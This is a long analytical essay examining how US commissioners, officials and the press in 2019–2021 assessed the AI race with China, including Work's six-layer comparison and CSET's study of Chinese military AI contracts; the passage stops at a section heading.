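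The measurements in these notes support the claim that China was gaining, especially in research. The commissioners based the date by which China would overtake the United States on other people's forecasts and their own sense of the trend. Schmidt described the report's recommendations as the commissioners' consensus and a distillation of "hundreds and hundreds of experts", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Consulting that many experts has some value, but a large group can also end up repeating the same few forecasts.

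### The military forecast

The executive summary contains a second ten-year forecast, separate from the one about national leadership. The commissioners wrote that the armed forces' "competitive military-technical advantage could be lost within the next decade" if the military did not adopt AI faster. Work repeated the warning when the commission released the report (Defense One, 2021).

This forecast concerns the armed forces, and its condition is much more precise than "if current trends do not change." That phrase covers everything from Chinese doctoral programs to American venture capital, which no single institution controls. The Pentagon controls how quickly it adopts AI, within the limits of its budget and the law, so an observer can check whether it met the condition. The predicted outcome is also milder, since a country can lose its advantage without falling behind.

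Either forecast could come true without the other. The United States could keep inventing the best AI and still lose its military advantage if its companies' products never reached its forces while Chinese companies' products reached China's. In 2019 the commissioners thought something like this was already happening. They judged, preliminarily, that the country was not turning its broad national strengths in AI "into specific national security advantages". The reverse, losing the lead in developing AI but keeping the military advantage, is less likely because American forces buy from American industry. The commissioners warned that without that lead, the country's military and intelligence agencies would have to use inferior systems or buy better ones abroad, perhaps from China.

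In comparing the two militaries, the commission had stronger evidence about the American side than the Chinese side. It had access to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and most of the officials it spoke to recognized that their organizations were "far from where they need to be". Officials rarely volunteer such criticism of their own organizations unless it is true, although some may have wanted a bigger budget. In its 2021 draft, the commission added that the government trailed commercial practice in most categories of AI, including basic business automation.

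The draft's assessment of China's forces relies largely on what their leaders said they wanted. It cites Chinese officers' talk of using AI for reconnaissance, electronic countermeasures and coordinated strikes, along with investment in drone swarms and competitions in which developers tested algorithms in war games. These activities were real, but an army that is training algorithms in simulations may be years from using them in combat. The American evidence justified the advice to move faster, but it could not establish that China would catch up within ten years.

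### Other assessments of the time

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published a scored comparison of the United States, China and the European Union in January 2021, the same month as the commission's draft. Its first comparison, in 2019, used 30 metrics in six categories: talent, research, development, hardware, adoption and data. The United States led in the first four and China in the last two. For the update, the center replaced the data for 15 of the metrics and added one metric.

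| | 2019 score | 2021 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.2 | 44.6 |
| China | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| European Union | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The American lead over China had grown slightly, from 11.9 points to 12.6, even though China had gained on the United States in more than half of the updated metrics. The analysts attributed the wider lead to American gains in metrics they weighted heavily, especially private investment. American AI startups had raised $8 billion more than Chinese ones in 2019. When the analysts adjusted the scores for labor force size, the United States led by 58.0 to 17.8, though China had narrowed that gap since the first edition.

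A change of 0.7 points is too small to mean much, particularly when about half of the metrics had no new data and could not move. Different weights could have reversed the change. But it is hard to see in these scores a gap that was "closing quickly", as the commissioners put it. The center concluded that China had not significantly reduced the overall gap, and that its steady progress could eventually erase the American lead. It predicted that this would happen unless Washington adopted a more active AI strategy, and it gave no date.

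The center and the commission agreed on which country was ahead and which was gaining, but not on how fast. The center had the better evidence because it had scored the same countries twice.

In Georgetown CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai had instead asked what each country was relatively good at, and denied that any one formula could show who was winning. They found China excellent at commercial applications and the United States strong in top talent, basic research and semiconductors. They thought the American strengths mattered more than a simple tally would suggest, because they take decades to build and are hard to buy or copy.

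They were also less sure than the commissioners that Beijing's billions in AI funding would work. The spending might succeed despite some waste, or it might distort the market, and the high valuations of Chinese AI companies could be a sign of a bubble. The commission's forecast is weaker for treating Chinese plans and subsidies almost entirely as strengths.

The commissioners almost certainly knew of these doubts. Their 2019 report lists two of the doubters, Elsa Kania and Jeffrey Ding, among the commission's advisers, and one of the commissioners, Matheny, was himself skeptical about China's data advantage. The forecast may have ended up as "a reasonable chance" because a consensus report needs wording that all its members can sign.

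### How the press reported it

The Axios headline, "China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns", changed the commission's sentence in three ways. The word "will" turned a statement about China's capability into a prediction. "Dominate" replaced "surpass", although one country can surpass another without dominating. The headline also replaced the open-ended condition about current trends with the condition that the United States invest more. The article itself was much more accurate. It opened with the United States' remaining lead of a few years and quoted the commission's forecast in full.

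The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) went further in its text, stating that China "could likely soon replace" the United States as the leader. This changed a decade to "soon" and dropped the condition. Schmidt and Work had criticized American readiness, writing that America was not prepared to defend or compete "in the AI era", but the headline turned this into a comparison with China. The Washington Times (2021) presented a choice between spending billions and being left "in China's dust", then quoted the letter's more careful words about peers and ambitions.

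Specialists who wrote about the report mostly preserved its ranking of the United States ahead of China. CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) discussed how the United States could "keep ahead of a rapidly gaining China", close to the commissioners' own wording. In the *South China Morning Post*, Klein led with the advice to compete without cutting all research and business ties. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* focused on the military forecast and identified slow adoption as the problem, but it warned of losing "the next big war", where the report had warned only of losing an advantage.

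The commissioners had made this kind of shortening easy by putting a conditional forecast in a summary where they also described a race for supremacy and called on Americans to "win the AI era". An editor writing a short headline was likely to keep the race and leave out the condition. But few people may have seen these headlines. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* observed that the national media had paid the report "scant attention", while senior officials were reading it closely and with admiration.

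## Robert Work's six-part comparison of the two countries

On 9 April 2021, about five weeks after the commission released its final report, Work gave the most explicit comparison that any of these officials made. He was briefing reporters at the Pentagon with Groen, and was correcting the reporter who thought he had put China "way ahead". He said AI was "a bundle of technologies", so the commission had divided it into six layers and asked which country had the advantage in each. By his count, each country led in three. He still judged the United States to be ahead overall because he thought its three layers mattered more.

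### The six layers

The commission called the six layers the AI stack and credited the idea to a 2018 paper by Andrew Moore, a computer scientist and commission member, and several colleagues. In a face recognition system that unlocks an office door, for example, talent is the engineers who design and maintain the system. Data is the labeled photographs it learns from. Hardware is the chips, storage and networks it runs on. Algorithms are the mathematical steps that turn a new photograph into a likely match. The application is the software that uses the match to open the door or keep it shut. Integration is the work of connecting all this to the building's existing cameras, locks and staff records. The commission considered talent the most essential layer because people create and manage all the others.

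| Layer | Who Work thought was ahead | The reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | The best people in the world want to work there |
| Data | China | It has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Hardware | United States | None, though he included "the West more broadly" |
| Algorithms | United States | None, and he added that China was "pushing hard" |
| Applications | China | It is "very good at that" |
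| Integration | China | It has a coherent strategy for the whole stack |

Work was more confident about some of these judgments than others. According to Rev's transcript, he said "we know" about hardware but "we think" about algorithms and integration. He gave almost no figures, and the chapter of the final report that defines the layers does not score the two countries on them, so most of the evidence has to come from other researchers who compared the countries at about the same time.

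### Talent, hardware and algorithms

Work's judgment on talent had the best evidence. CSET found that well over 80 percent of the international students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there, including those from China, and saw no sign that the rate had recently declined. Other studies showed that most of the AI researchers China had trained were living abroad. These figures are strong evidence because they record where people chose to live.

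Work acknowledged that the United States could lose its advantage unless it was smart about immigration. Nearly one in two top AI researchers comes from China, according to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*. Each time a Chinese researcher moves home from the United States, the United States loses a researcher and China gains one. By 2025 the United States was losing ground to China in both developing and attracting top researchers, according to *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from ITIF, the think tank that runs the Center for Data Innovation.

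Work was right to be confident about hardware, if he meant the West as a whole. Imbrie and colleagues reported in their January 2020 brief that American companies had nearly half of the $469 billion world semiconductor market in 2018. Almost all the firms that made chip-manufacturing equipment were American, Dutch or Japanese. Chinese companies had started to design their own AI chips, but had succeeded mainly with chips for running finished models. Developers everywhere still trained models mostly on chips from the American company Nvidia.

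But the United States was itself a generation or two behind in manufacturing, and American companies designed many advanced chips that they could not make at home. Chipmakers label each generation in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Intel planned to start making 7-nanometer chips in the United States in 2022, and the Taiwanese company TSMC planned to make 5-nanometer chips in Arizona from about 2024. By then, according to CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense*, the newest chips would probably be at 3 nanometers and would all come from Taiwan.

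When the commission released its report in March, Work said that the United States had a two-generation lead over China in advanced hardware but was "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind, as the consulting firm WestExec quoted him. He meant the distance between China and Taiwan. The lead would last only as long as American companies could buy from Taiwanese factories.

The evidence shows a smaller American lead in algorithms. The Center for Data Innovation found that American AI papers in 2019 received 40 percent more citations than the world average for similar papers, while Chinese papers received about 20 percent fewer. In 2018, China published 24,929 AI papers and the United States published 16,233. Multiplying each country's number of papers by its citation rate puts the United States ahead by about 14 percent. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures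 come from different years, but a lead that small is consistent with Work's view that China could catch up within five to ten years.

Imbrie and colleagues cited other evidence of an American lead. American-owned companies had developed most of the notable new algorithms of the previous couple of years. The leading example they gave was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google's parent company. American companies had also built the main software toolkits that AI researchers used, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. Imbrie and colleagues doubted that the algorithms or toolkits would give either country a lasting advantage, because researchers published their methods and companies gave the toolkits away.

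### What China's data could and could not do

Many people outside the commission shared Work's view of China's data. The best-known version came from Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote *AI Superpowers*. CSET's *Messier than Oil* quotes him as writing that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". China did have more than 800 million mobile internet users, and many of them used WeChat, an app that handles so much of daily life that it collects unusually detailed data about each person.

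The comparison of data to oil is flawed because data, unlike oil, varies greatly with the use it is meant for. A model learns the connection between the examples in its training data and the answers that go with them. A bank with millions of payment records, with the fraudulent ones marked, can train a model to detect fraud. The same records are useless for training a model to recognize faces, because they contain no faces. Street-camera footage can help with faces and traffic, but not with translating a contract or identifying a submarine by its sound. People also have to label much of the footage before engineers can train a model on it.

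Quantity is also only one of the things that make data useful. According to the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, Matt Sheehan, who studied China's technology industry at MacroPolo, listed it as one of five dimensions of data. Diversity also matters, and American companies probably had more diverse data. Imbrie and colleagues pointed out that the most valuable American technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, while their Chinese counterparts earned nearly all of theirs in China. An American company could therefore learn from customers in many countries, and had at least as many users of different nationalities as a comparable Chinese company.

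China's consumer data was even less useful for military AI. The Chinese government can requisition companies' data for its armed forces, which the American government can't do. But commercial data often has no military use, according to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of a CSET study of the two militaries. Shopping records, for example, don't show what an enemy radar looks like. Imbrie and colleagues noted that the American armed forces had sensors around the world that gathered more data, from more places and with greater precision, than those of any close rival. But the Pentagon stored much of this data in separate systems and in forms that engineers could not use.

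Work was partly right about privacy. China's government could watch its citizens in ways that American law would not allow. But after public complaints and security breaches, Chinese companies were beginning to face privacy rules, which were vague enough to hold some companies back. Officials in Beijing also struggled to combine data from different companies and levels of government.

The evidence did not support Work's claim that China had an advantage in data for AI in general. The Center for Data Innovation did put China ahead in data, which seems to support him, but that lead was in quantity. One of its measures was the amount of data from connected devices, as ITIF (2019) explained, and in 2021 it said only that China "likely" still generated the most data. Imbrie and colleagues concluded, more convincingly, that neither country had a general advantage in data, and that a comparison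 makes sense only for a particular industry, application or company. China had an advantage in data about Chinese consumers, which helped its companies build products for those consumers. The commissioners themselves had made much the same objection to claims of a general advantage in 2019.

### Facial recognition and mobile payments

China's lead in applications was more convincing because the products were in daily use. Schmidt cited facial recognition and electronic payments. Another commissioner, Oracle's chief executive Safra Catz, said a focused strategy had let China leapfrog the United States in facial recognition (Malloy, 2021, *Can the US win the AI race with China?*). CSET's finding that China had a disproportionate share of the leading papers on computer vision and surveillance also suggests a lead in this area.

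A country could lead in facial recognition by having more accurate systems or by using them more. Testing both countries' systems on the same photographs would show which were more accurate, and counting cameras and users would show which country used them more. Schmidt and Catz, both experienced executives, gave their opinions without either kind of evidence. China very plausibly did use the technology more, since its government wanted to identify people in public places and faced little legal resistance. But Schmidt told Axios that mass surveillance might not be an area where the United States needed to be ahead.

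Work was much more worried about payments and e-commerce, where he thought China was five years ahead, which he called "a very big deal". Hundreds of millions of people in China paid for things with their phones. AI helps payment systems catch fraud and decide who gets credit, but the basic service depends on phones, bank connections and shops that accept it. Americans had less reason to switch because their credit cards already worked well. The lead in mobile payments is therefore better evidence that China adopted a new service quickly than that its AI was five years ahead. Mobile payments did give Chinese companies a large business in which to use AI, and records they could use to improve it.

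The Center for Data Innovation also ranked China ahead in adoption, using measures such as the percentage of firms adopting AI. But it had no new adoption data for its 2021 update and reused its 2019 scores, so its evidence for this layer was about two years old when Work spoke.

Work thought China was "a little bit ahead" in fielding applications at scale, and that the United States could catch up. His ranking seems fair for large consumer and surveillance systems inside China, but it would be harder to defend for applications worldwide, because American technology companies did a much larger share of their business abroad than Chinese companies did.

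### Integration and the value of a strategy

Work's verdict on integration is the weakest of the six, partly because he used the word differently from the commission. The commission had defined integration as the engineering task of fitting an AI system into existing data flows, decisions, old equipment and testing, and warned that people had historically underestimated how hard this was. Work gave China the lead because it had a coherent strategy to bring the whole stack together for national advantage. A government can have an excellent strategy even if its engineers still struggle to connect a new model to an old database.

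China had a strategy. Its 2017 plan set goals for the whole country, and ministries, universities and companies had their own plans. The commissioners looked for an American equivalent and reported in NSCAI's chapter on competition that they could not find a strategy with the organization and resources to win. Work repeated this to the reporters. His judgment on integration was mostly a criticism of the US government, and it supported the commission's main recommendation that the White House take charge of technology policy.

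Chips are a good test of whether a coherent Chinese strategy leads to success. Nearly 20 years before Imbrie and colleagues wrote, Chinese officials had set out to develop a competitor to the x86 processor, the type found in most personal computers, but the Chinese alternatives were still far behind. A state campaign in the 1990s to build a chip manufacturing industry had produced no company that could keep up with foreign leaders. China's most successful chipmaker, SMIC, had kept its distance from officials in its early years. The United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms without the kind of strategy that Work wanted. This shows that having a strategy is poor evidence of being ahead, though it doesn't prove that strategies are useless.

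A researcher could measure integration by the share of each country's trial AI systems that reached regular use and how long that took. Work cited no such data, and the commission knew far more about the Pentagon's failures than about China's.

Later observers have described China's approach in similar terms. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that China was pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) went further and judged China to be the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack. That gives Work's idea more substance than it had in 2021, but self-sufficiency is a third meaning of integration, because a country might make everything itself and still combine the parts badly.

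### How the weights decide the result

Each country leads in three of the six layers, so the comparison is a tie if all layers count equally. If talent, hardware and algorithms each count for 20 percent of the total and the other three for about 13 percent each, the United States wins by 60 to 40. Reversing the weights gives China the same 60 to 40 win, without any change in either country.

Work chose the first option because he thought talent, hardware and algorithms were "so central and important to the stack". Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* explained this by placing the American advantages in the more fundamental layers and the Chinese ones mostly in the more visible upper layers. That fits China's leads in applications and integration but not its lead in data, which the same article called the second most fundamental layer. If the more fundamental layers matter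 more, China's lead in data should count for a lot.

Algorithms may also deserve less weight than Work gave them if Imbrie and colleagues were right that new methods spread too quickly to give anyone a lasting advantage. Schmidt similarly told Axios that exports of hardware were much easier to control than exports of algorithms, which inevitably cross borders.

Work could have made a better argument from the size of each lead. He said the United States led in hardware by two generations, while China led in fielding applications by "a little bit". Even if all the layers count equally, a large lead in one should outweigh a small lead in another. But he told the reporters only that each country was "ahead or slightly ahead" in its three layers, without saying which leads were slight. Groen had just said that measuring an advantage in AI was very difficult, and Work agreed.

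The result depends as much on which categories are compared as on how they are weighted. The Center for Data Innovation had also used six categories, and five of them roughly match Work's, with research in place of algorithms and adoption in place of applications. The center and Work agreed on who was ahead in all five. Work's sixth category was integration, where he thought China led, while the center's was development, which covers startups and investment and where the United States led easily. This difference turns Work's tie into an American lead of four to two.

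Most of the American lead in the center's scoring came from development, which carried 25 of the 100 available points. The United States scored 15.5 of them and China 4.1. Without development, the American total falls from 44.6 to 29.1 and the Chinese total from 32.0 to 27.9. The center's analysts acknowledged choosing the weights by their own judgment of what mattered. When they adjusted for labor force size, China fell from second place to third, behind the European Union.

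By 2026, Rhodium's analysts had divided the AI stack into eight layers, without separate ones for talent or data. Their list included energy, where they found China ahead, and critical raw materials, where they called it dominant. They argued that the usual focus on chips, cloud computing and models "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". Adding energy and raw materials to Work's six layers would turn his tie into a Chinese lead of five to three. Rhodium also compared China with a group of American allies and partners, as well as with the United States. That broader comparison is closer to what Work meant when he credited hardware to the West.

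How much weight each of the six parts deserves depends on the question. Talent, hardware and algorithms matter most for predicting which country will invent the next important AI system, while applications and integration matter more for predicting which will first put existing systems to wide use. Work's comparison therefore roughly shows the United States ahead in invention and China ahead in adoption. His overall verdict gives priority to invention, which is odd for a commission whose harshest criticism was about adoption.

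His conclusion still seems right, though less because of the weights than because the evidence for the American leads was better. People had measured the retention of researchers and the market for advanced chips. Of China's three leads, the one in applications was credible for some uses, the one in data was much narrower than Work suggested, and the one in integration rested on a judgment about planning. Work also double counted to some extent, because the same hundreds of millions of users gave Chinese companies both their data and their most successful applications. The American leads in talent and algorithms overlap too, since talented researchers write the algorithms, but hardware would still be a separate lead.

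### Three leads in the headline

Breaking Defense's headline was accurate, since Work did say that China led in three of the six areas. "US Leads China in 3 of 6 AI Areas" would have been just as accurate but left the opposite impression. Neither headline would have included his conclusion that the United States had a narrow lead. The article did much better, giving that conclusion in its first sentence and quoting his reasons for it.

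The naval magazine Seapower covered the same briefing under a less alarming headline, *Clock Ticking for Strategy to Maintain U.S. Global Lead in Artificial Intelligence* (Doyle, 2021). The article listed both countries' advantages and quoted Work's statement that China was not ahead.

But Work wanted his audience to be alarmed. Near the end of the briefing, he said the country should treat the competition the way a politician treats an election: "You have to run like you're losing".

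## What serving Pentagon leaders said about China's military AI

Work was out of office and could compare the two countries layer by layer, while serving Pentagon leaders said less. Two defense secretaries and two heads of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center warned publicly about China's military AI between 2019 and 2021. All four talked about how fast China was moving and what it wanted, but none said that it had overtaken the United States.

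### Esper and the race to get there first

Esper built his November 2019 speech to the commission's conference around the 1991 Gulf War, in which he had served as a young infantry officer. He said laser-guided bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS had made Soviet equipment obsolete within days, and America's rivals had been trying to catch up ever since. He thought AI could shift the balance of military power again, because the first country to harness it would have a decisive advantage in battle for many years. The United States had to convert the world's most advanced military to new systems, he said, while China believed it could "leapfrog our current technology" and go straight to the next generation.

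Leapfrogging works best for a country with little old equipment to replace, and China had a lot. In 2017 its president, Xi Jinping, told the People's Liberation Army to speed up "intelligentization", China's term for the military use of AI and related technologies. In the same speech, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, he called on it to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, so it was pursuing both goals at once.

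Esper said that the United States had to get there first on AI "and then maintain that lead", which implies that no country had got there yet. He also said the country had been "asleep at the switch" about China for quite some time, and that he had told European allies not to dismiss the warnings as American scaremongering.

### Shanahan and Groen

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Groen's predecessor at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019. He wrote in his prepared statement that Chinese and Russian investments in military AI "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages", which implies that the United States still had those advantages.

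Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, went further than her witness. She said that Russia and China have in some cases "already surpassed, or will soon surpass, our technologies", according to the published hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). She was discussing hypersonic weapons, directed energy, AI, 5G and quantum computing together, and did not say which of them she meant.

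Groen used stronger language than Shanahan. At the April 2021 briefing with Work, he said the Chinese were "surging forward in their capability" and asked what Chinese dominance by 2030, if that was their intention, would mean for the United States. He cited forecasts that AI could add as much as 26 percent to China's GDP and 15 percent to America's over about the same period. Those forecasts cover whole economies, which can gain a lot from AI in factories and shops without much benefit to their militaries.

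A reporter then asked Groen whether he agreed with Schmidt that China was perhaps two years behind, or thought the American lead was larger. Groen said such an advantage was hard to measure, then pointed to American universities, which he called unsurpassed, and to small American companies. He suggested that the contest might come down to China's organizational efficiency against American innovation, according to Rev's transcript.

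Seapower (2021) made Groen's remarks sound more like a forecast than they were. It quoted Work's statement that China was not ahead, attributed "But that could change" to Groen, and then quoted Groen on China's declared intent to dominate by 2030. In the transcript, Groen mentions that intent several minutes before Work's statement, so he wasn't responding to it.

Work also said that General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-highest military officer, was not satisfied with the Joint Requirements Oversight Council and wanted to change it. The council is a panel of senior officers that reviews what new weapons must be able to do. Work used Hyten's complaint about the Pentagon's own procedures to argue that the department was moving too slowly.

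### Austin's 600 projects

Austin was just as careful in July 2021. VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence* quoted him as saying that Beijing "already talks about using AI" for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. VOA's reporter also wrote that Austin had warned against letting the United States "lose more ground", which implies that it had already lost some. But in the supporting quotation, Austin said only that the Pentagon urgently needed to develop AI further.

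He also said that the Pentagon had more than 600 AI efforts under way, "significantly more than just a year ago", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The number shows that the department was busy, but it is hard to conclude more from it, because an effort might be a large program or a small trial and there was no Chinese figure for comparison.

A senator again made the bolder claim. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, told the same audience that in many areas Chinese competitors were launching products and technologies before any Western rival.

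In his broadest comparison, Austin implied that the Chinese military as a whole was not yet a peer. He said in a speech to the Reagan National Defense Forum that it was "on pace to become a peer competitor", first in Asia and later worldwide, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Austin Tells Reagan Forum How U.S. Will Take on Challenge of China*.

The Pentagon said so when it believed China was ahead. Its 2020 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power listed shipbuilding, land-based conventional missiles and air defense systems as areas where China had matched or passed the United States. The list did not include AI.

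### Drones for sale

China's ambition is easy to document from the 2017 plan and the study session on AI that Xi led for the Communist Party's Politburo in October 2018. CNAS (2019) pointed out that such sessions are reserved for high-priority issues. It is much harder to find out what China's armed forces could do with AI. The officials had classified intelligence on this, but outsiders checking their warnings have to work from exports, news reports and purchasing records.

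In 2019, Esper said that China was already selling some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and was preparing to sell stealth drones once they were ready. He also said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* shortened this last claim to a belief that China was selling lethal autonomous drones. The omission of "advertised" matters because manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate in advertisements.

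In 2021 Groen said that China was exporting autonomous systems, without ethical controls or transparency, to countries with "some pretty ugly conflicts". He didn't name the systems or the countries.

Exports are good evidence that China could build military drones that other countries wanted, but weak evidence about its AI, because a pilot on the ground can fly a drone by remote control. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021), CSET's study of Chinese military purchasing, found that Chinese defense engineers often mixed up the terms "unmanned" and "autonomous". Even real autonomy need not involve modern AI, since the Pentagon's definition of AI was broad enough to cover decades-old autopilots.

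### What the Chinese military was buying

*Harnessed Lightning* came out in October 2021, after all four officials had given their warnings. It is the most detailed public evidence from the period because it examines what Chinese buyers had ordered instead of what Chinese officers had written about the future.

The researchers started with 66,207 purchasing notices that military units and state-owned defense companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, 18,354 of which were public. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some where "learning" meant military education, which left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public total.

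They sorted these by use, with 41 left over that fitted no category:

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 121 | A $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | A system for processing text in several languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Tools for predicting equipment faults |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A system for sorting online public opinion |
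| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for a naval aviation university |
| Command and control | 15 | Software to help battalion and company commanders decide |
| Target recognition | 14 | A database of typical targets at sea |

Much of this list resembles the Pentagon's own early AI projects. Shanahan had told the senators that his center was starting with helicopter maintenance, disaster relief and the analysis of surveillance images. The small number of command contracts is more surprising, because Chinese strategists expected AI to transform decisions in battle. Either the military was buying less of this technology than the strategists' writing suggested, or the important projects were secret, which Fedasiuk and colleagues thought likely.

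The records give some support to Groen's claim that technology flowed from Chinese companies into the armed forces. Of the 273 suppliers the researchers identified, 166 were private companies, and most of these had fewer than 50 employees. Groen had mentioned large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, but the typical supplier in the records was a small, young firm that specialized in software or sensors.

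The contracts also partly support Esper's statement that Beijing was investing in cheap, long-range unmanned submarines. Five were for autonomous underwater vehicles, mostly small or medium-sized ones for surveillance. Chinese engineers were making progress in tests. In 2020 one vehicle dived below 10,000 meters in the Mariana Trench, and another spent 37 days crossing 1,250 miles of the South China Sea. But CSET had concluded in an earlier analysis that such systems still had "a long way to go" before they could hunt submarines. Esper had said only that Beijing believed these vehicles could counter American naval power.

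### The spending estimate

The AI contracts were small. Only 205 of the 343 listed a price, and these averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. The largest, at $3 million, was for a platform to manage drone data.

To estimate a national figure, Fedasiuk and colleagues took China's official defense budget of $209 billion and assumed that 41 percent of it went to equipment, as in 2017, the last year with detailed data. That gave about $86 billion, and 1.9 percent of that was $1.6 billion a year. They treated this as a minimum because it excluded secret projects and most research spending.

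The true figure could be lower, though, because the calculation treats 1.9 percent of the number of contracts as 1.9 percent of the money. If the average AI contract was worth half as much as the average equipment contract, the estimate would be $800 million. The omissions the researchers listed make the estimate too low and may well have a larger effect, but nobody can tell from public records.

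The researchers took their upper limit from an earlier CSET estimate that China had spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defense-related AI research in 2018. That estimate covers only research, so it doesn't cap the military's combined spending on research and equipment. The researchers' own summary, "low billions", is about as precise as the evidence allows.

They judged this roughly equal to American spending. Analyses of the Pentagon's budget put its 2020 spending on AI at between $800 million and $1.3 billion, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. China was spending more if only the first amount counts, but the United States was probably spending more if both do, since its total was then $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The larger American total seems the fairer match because the Chinese sample included many drones and other vehicles.

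According to CSET's summary, the *South China Morning Post*'s article on the study focused on the more striking possibility that the Chinese military "could be investing more" than the American one. The figures allow for that, but the study concluded that the two militaries' investment was "roughly equivalent."

### From a contract to a working weapon

A contract award shows that a buyer wanted something and a supplier agreed to provide it, but not that the product arrived, that it worked, or that soldiers learned to use it. The buyer may not have been a military unit, either. The five main branches of the armed forces awarded only a little over half of the 343 contracts. The biggest single buyer, with 82, was a state-owned aerospace company and its subsidiaries, and some of its purchases were probably parts or software for products it had yet to finish.

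For most of the vehicles that contracts called "intelligent," Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell what kind of machine learning was used, if any. They concluded that some limited uses of drone swarms appeared to be operational. For target recognition, they had to rely on research papers, in which Chinese military researchers and defense engineers reported accuracy above 80 percent, often on stationary objects seen from overhead. An error rate near 20 percent would be dangerous in a weapon that chose its own targets.

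Military AI also depends on the equipment around it. A target-recognition program is not much use to a unit without a data link to receive its results. Fedasiuk and colleagues quoted the analyst Dean Cheng, who wrote that some Chinese units had drones and networked sensors while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns.

The most dramatic sign of progress was a June 2021 report in Chinese media that an AI system had beaten a top Chinese pilot in a simulated dogfight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar program. AI opponents are useful for training, particularly for an air force with little recent combat experience, and the purchasing records suggest that Chinese units were buying more AI-based simulators. But a simulator can give the AI the exact positions of both aircraft, which in a real fight it would have to estimate from sensors that an enemy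 was trying to jam.

DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told senators how easily AI systems could fail when he testified alongside Shanahan in 2019. He gave the example of a highly trained image-recognition system that had classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Engineers in the United States and China were building on the same kind of machine learning, so either country could buy a system with the same weakness.

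## Nicolas Chaillan's resignation and his claim that it was over

In October 2021, soon after leaving the Air Force, Chaillan said that China had overtaken the United States in AI, a claim that none of these four Pentagon leaders made. At first he seemed to be saying that the United States could not recover.

Chaillan had moved to the United States from France, become a citizen and worked as a technology entrepreneur before joining the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon hired him in August 2018 on a contract meant for outside experts, and he became the Air Force's chief software officer in May 2019, according to FedScoop's *Air Force software chief Nic Chaillan resigns*. He spent much of his time promoting DevSecOps, in which programmers, security specialists and operators build software together and release small updates often, instead of delivering a finished system after several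 years. He also helped start Platform One, a shared system for writing military software. Programs built on it automatically received the security approval that usually took months.

### The resignation letter

Defense One's *US Air Force's First Software Chief Steps Down* (2021) reported that Chaillan posted his resignation letter on LinkedIn on 2 September 2021 and that the Air Force accepted it the same day. He wanted more time with his family, but most of his reasons for leaving were about the job.

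Lack of money was a large part of why Chaillan resigned. His office had no funding for that year or the next, and no authorized staff position. He said "one of the main reasons" he was leaving was the Pentagon's failure to deliver Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect the sensors of all the armed services in one network. The Joint Staff had asked him for a first working version within four months. He had defined the work and started on it when he learned that there was no money for it in fiscal 2022. Nextgov/FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* quotes him as writing that the department "could not even find" $20 million.

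He also complained that he lacked authority. He said he and the Air Force's chief information officer, Lauren Knausenberger, had been "running in circles" trying to fix basic IT that any organization outside government would find trivial. He claimed he could have fixed the department's IT in six months if his superiors had let him. He called their refusal to make DevSecOps mandatory "borderline criminal". By his count, the Pentagon had 100,000 software developers, and they shared almost no code between the services.

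Chaillan's best-known complaint was that the Pentagon kept putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no relevant experience in charge of cloud computing and network security for one to four million users. He wrote that nobody would put a pilot in a cockpit without extensive training, and asked why anyone would expect a person with no IT experience to succeed.

Chaillan listed among his achievements his team's help in putting AI aboard military jets as a kind of copilot. Writing as a parent, he warned that in 20 years American children would "have no chance competing" with China, which had so many more people. But he said the United States could still win by being "smarter, more efficient, and forward-leaning", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

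That passage is about population, which is weak evidence about AI. India has about as many people as China, but US officials were not warning in 2021 that India had won in AI.

### The interview and the correction

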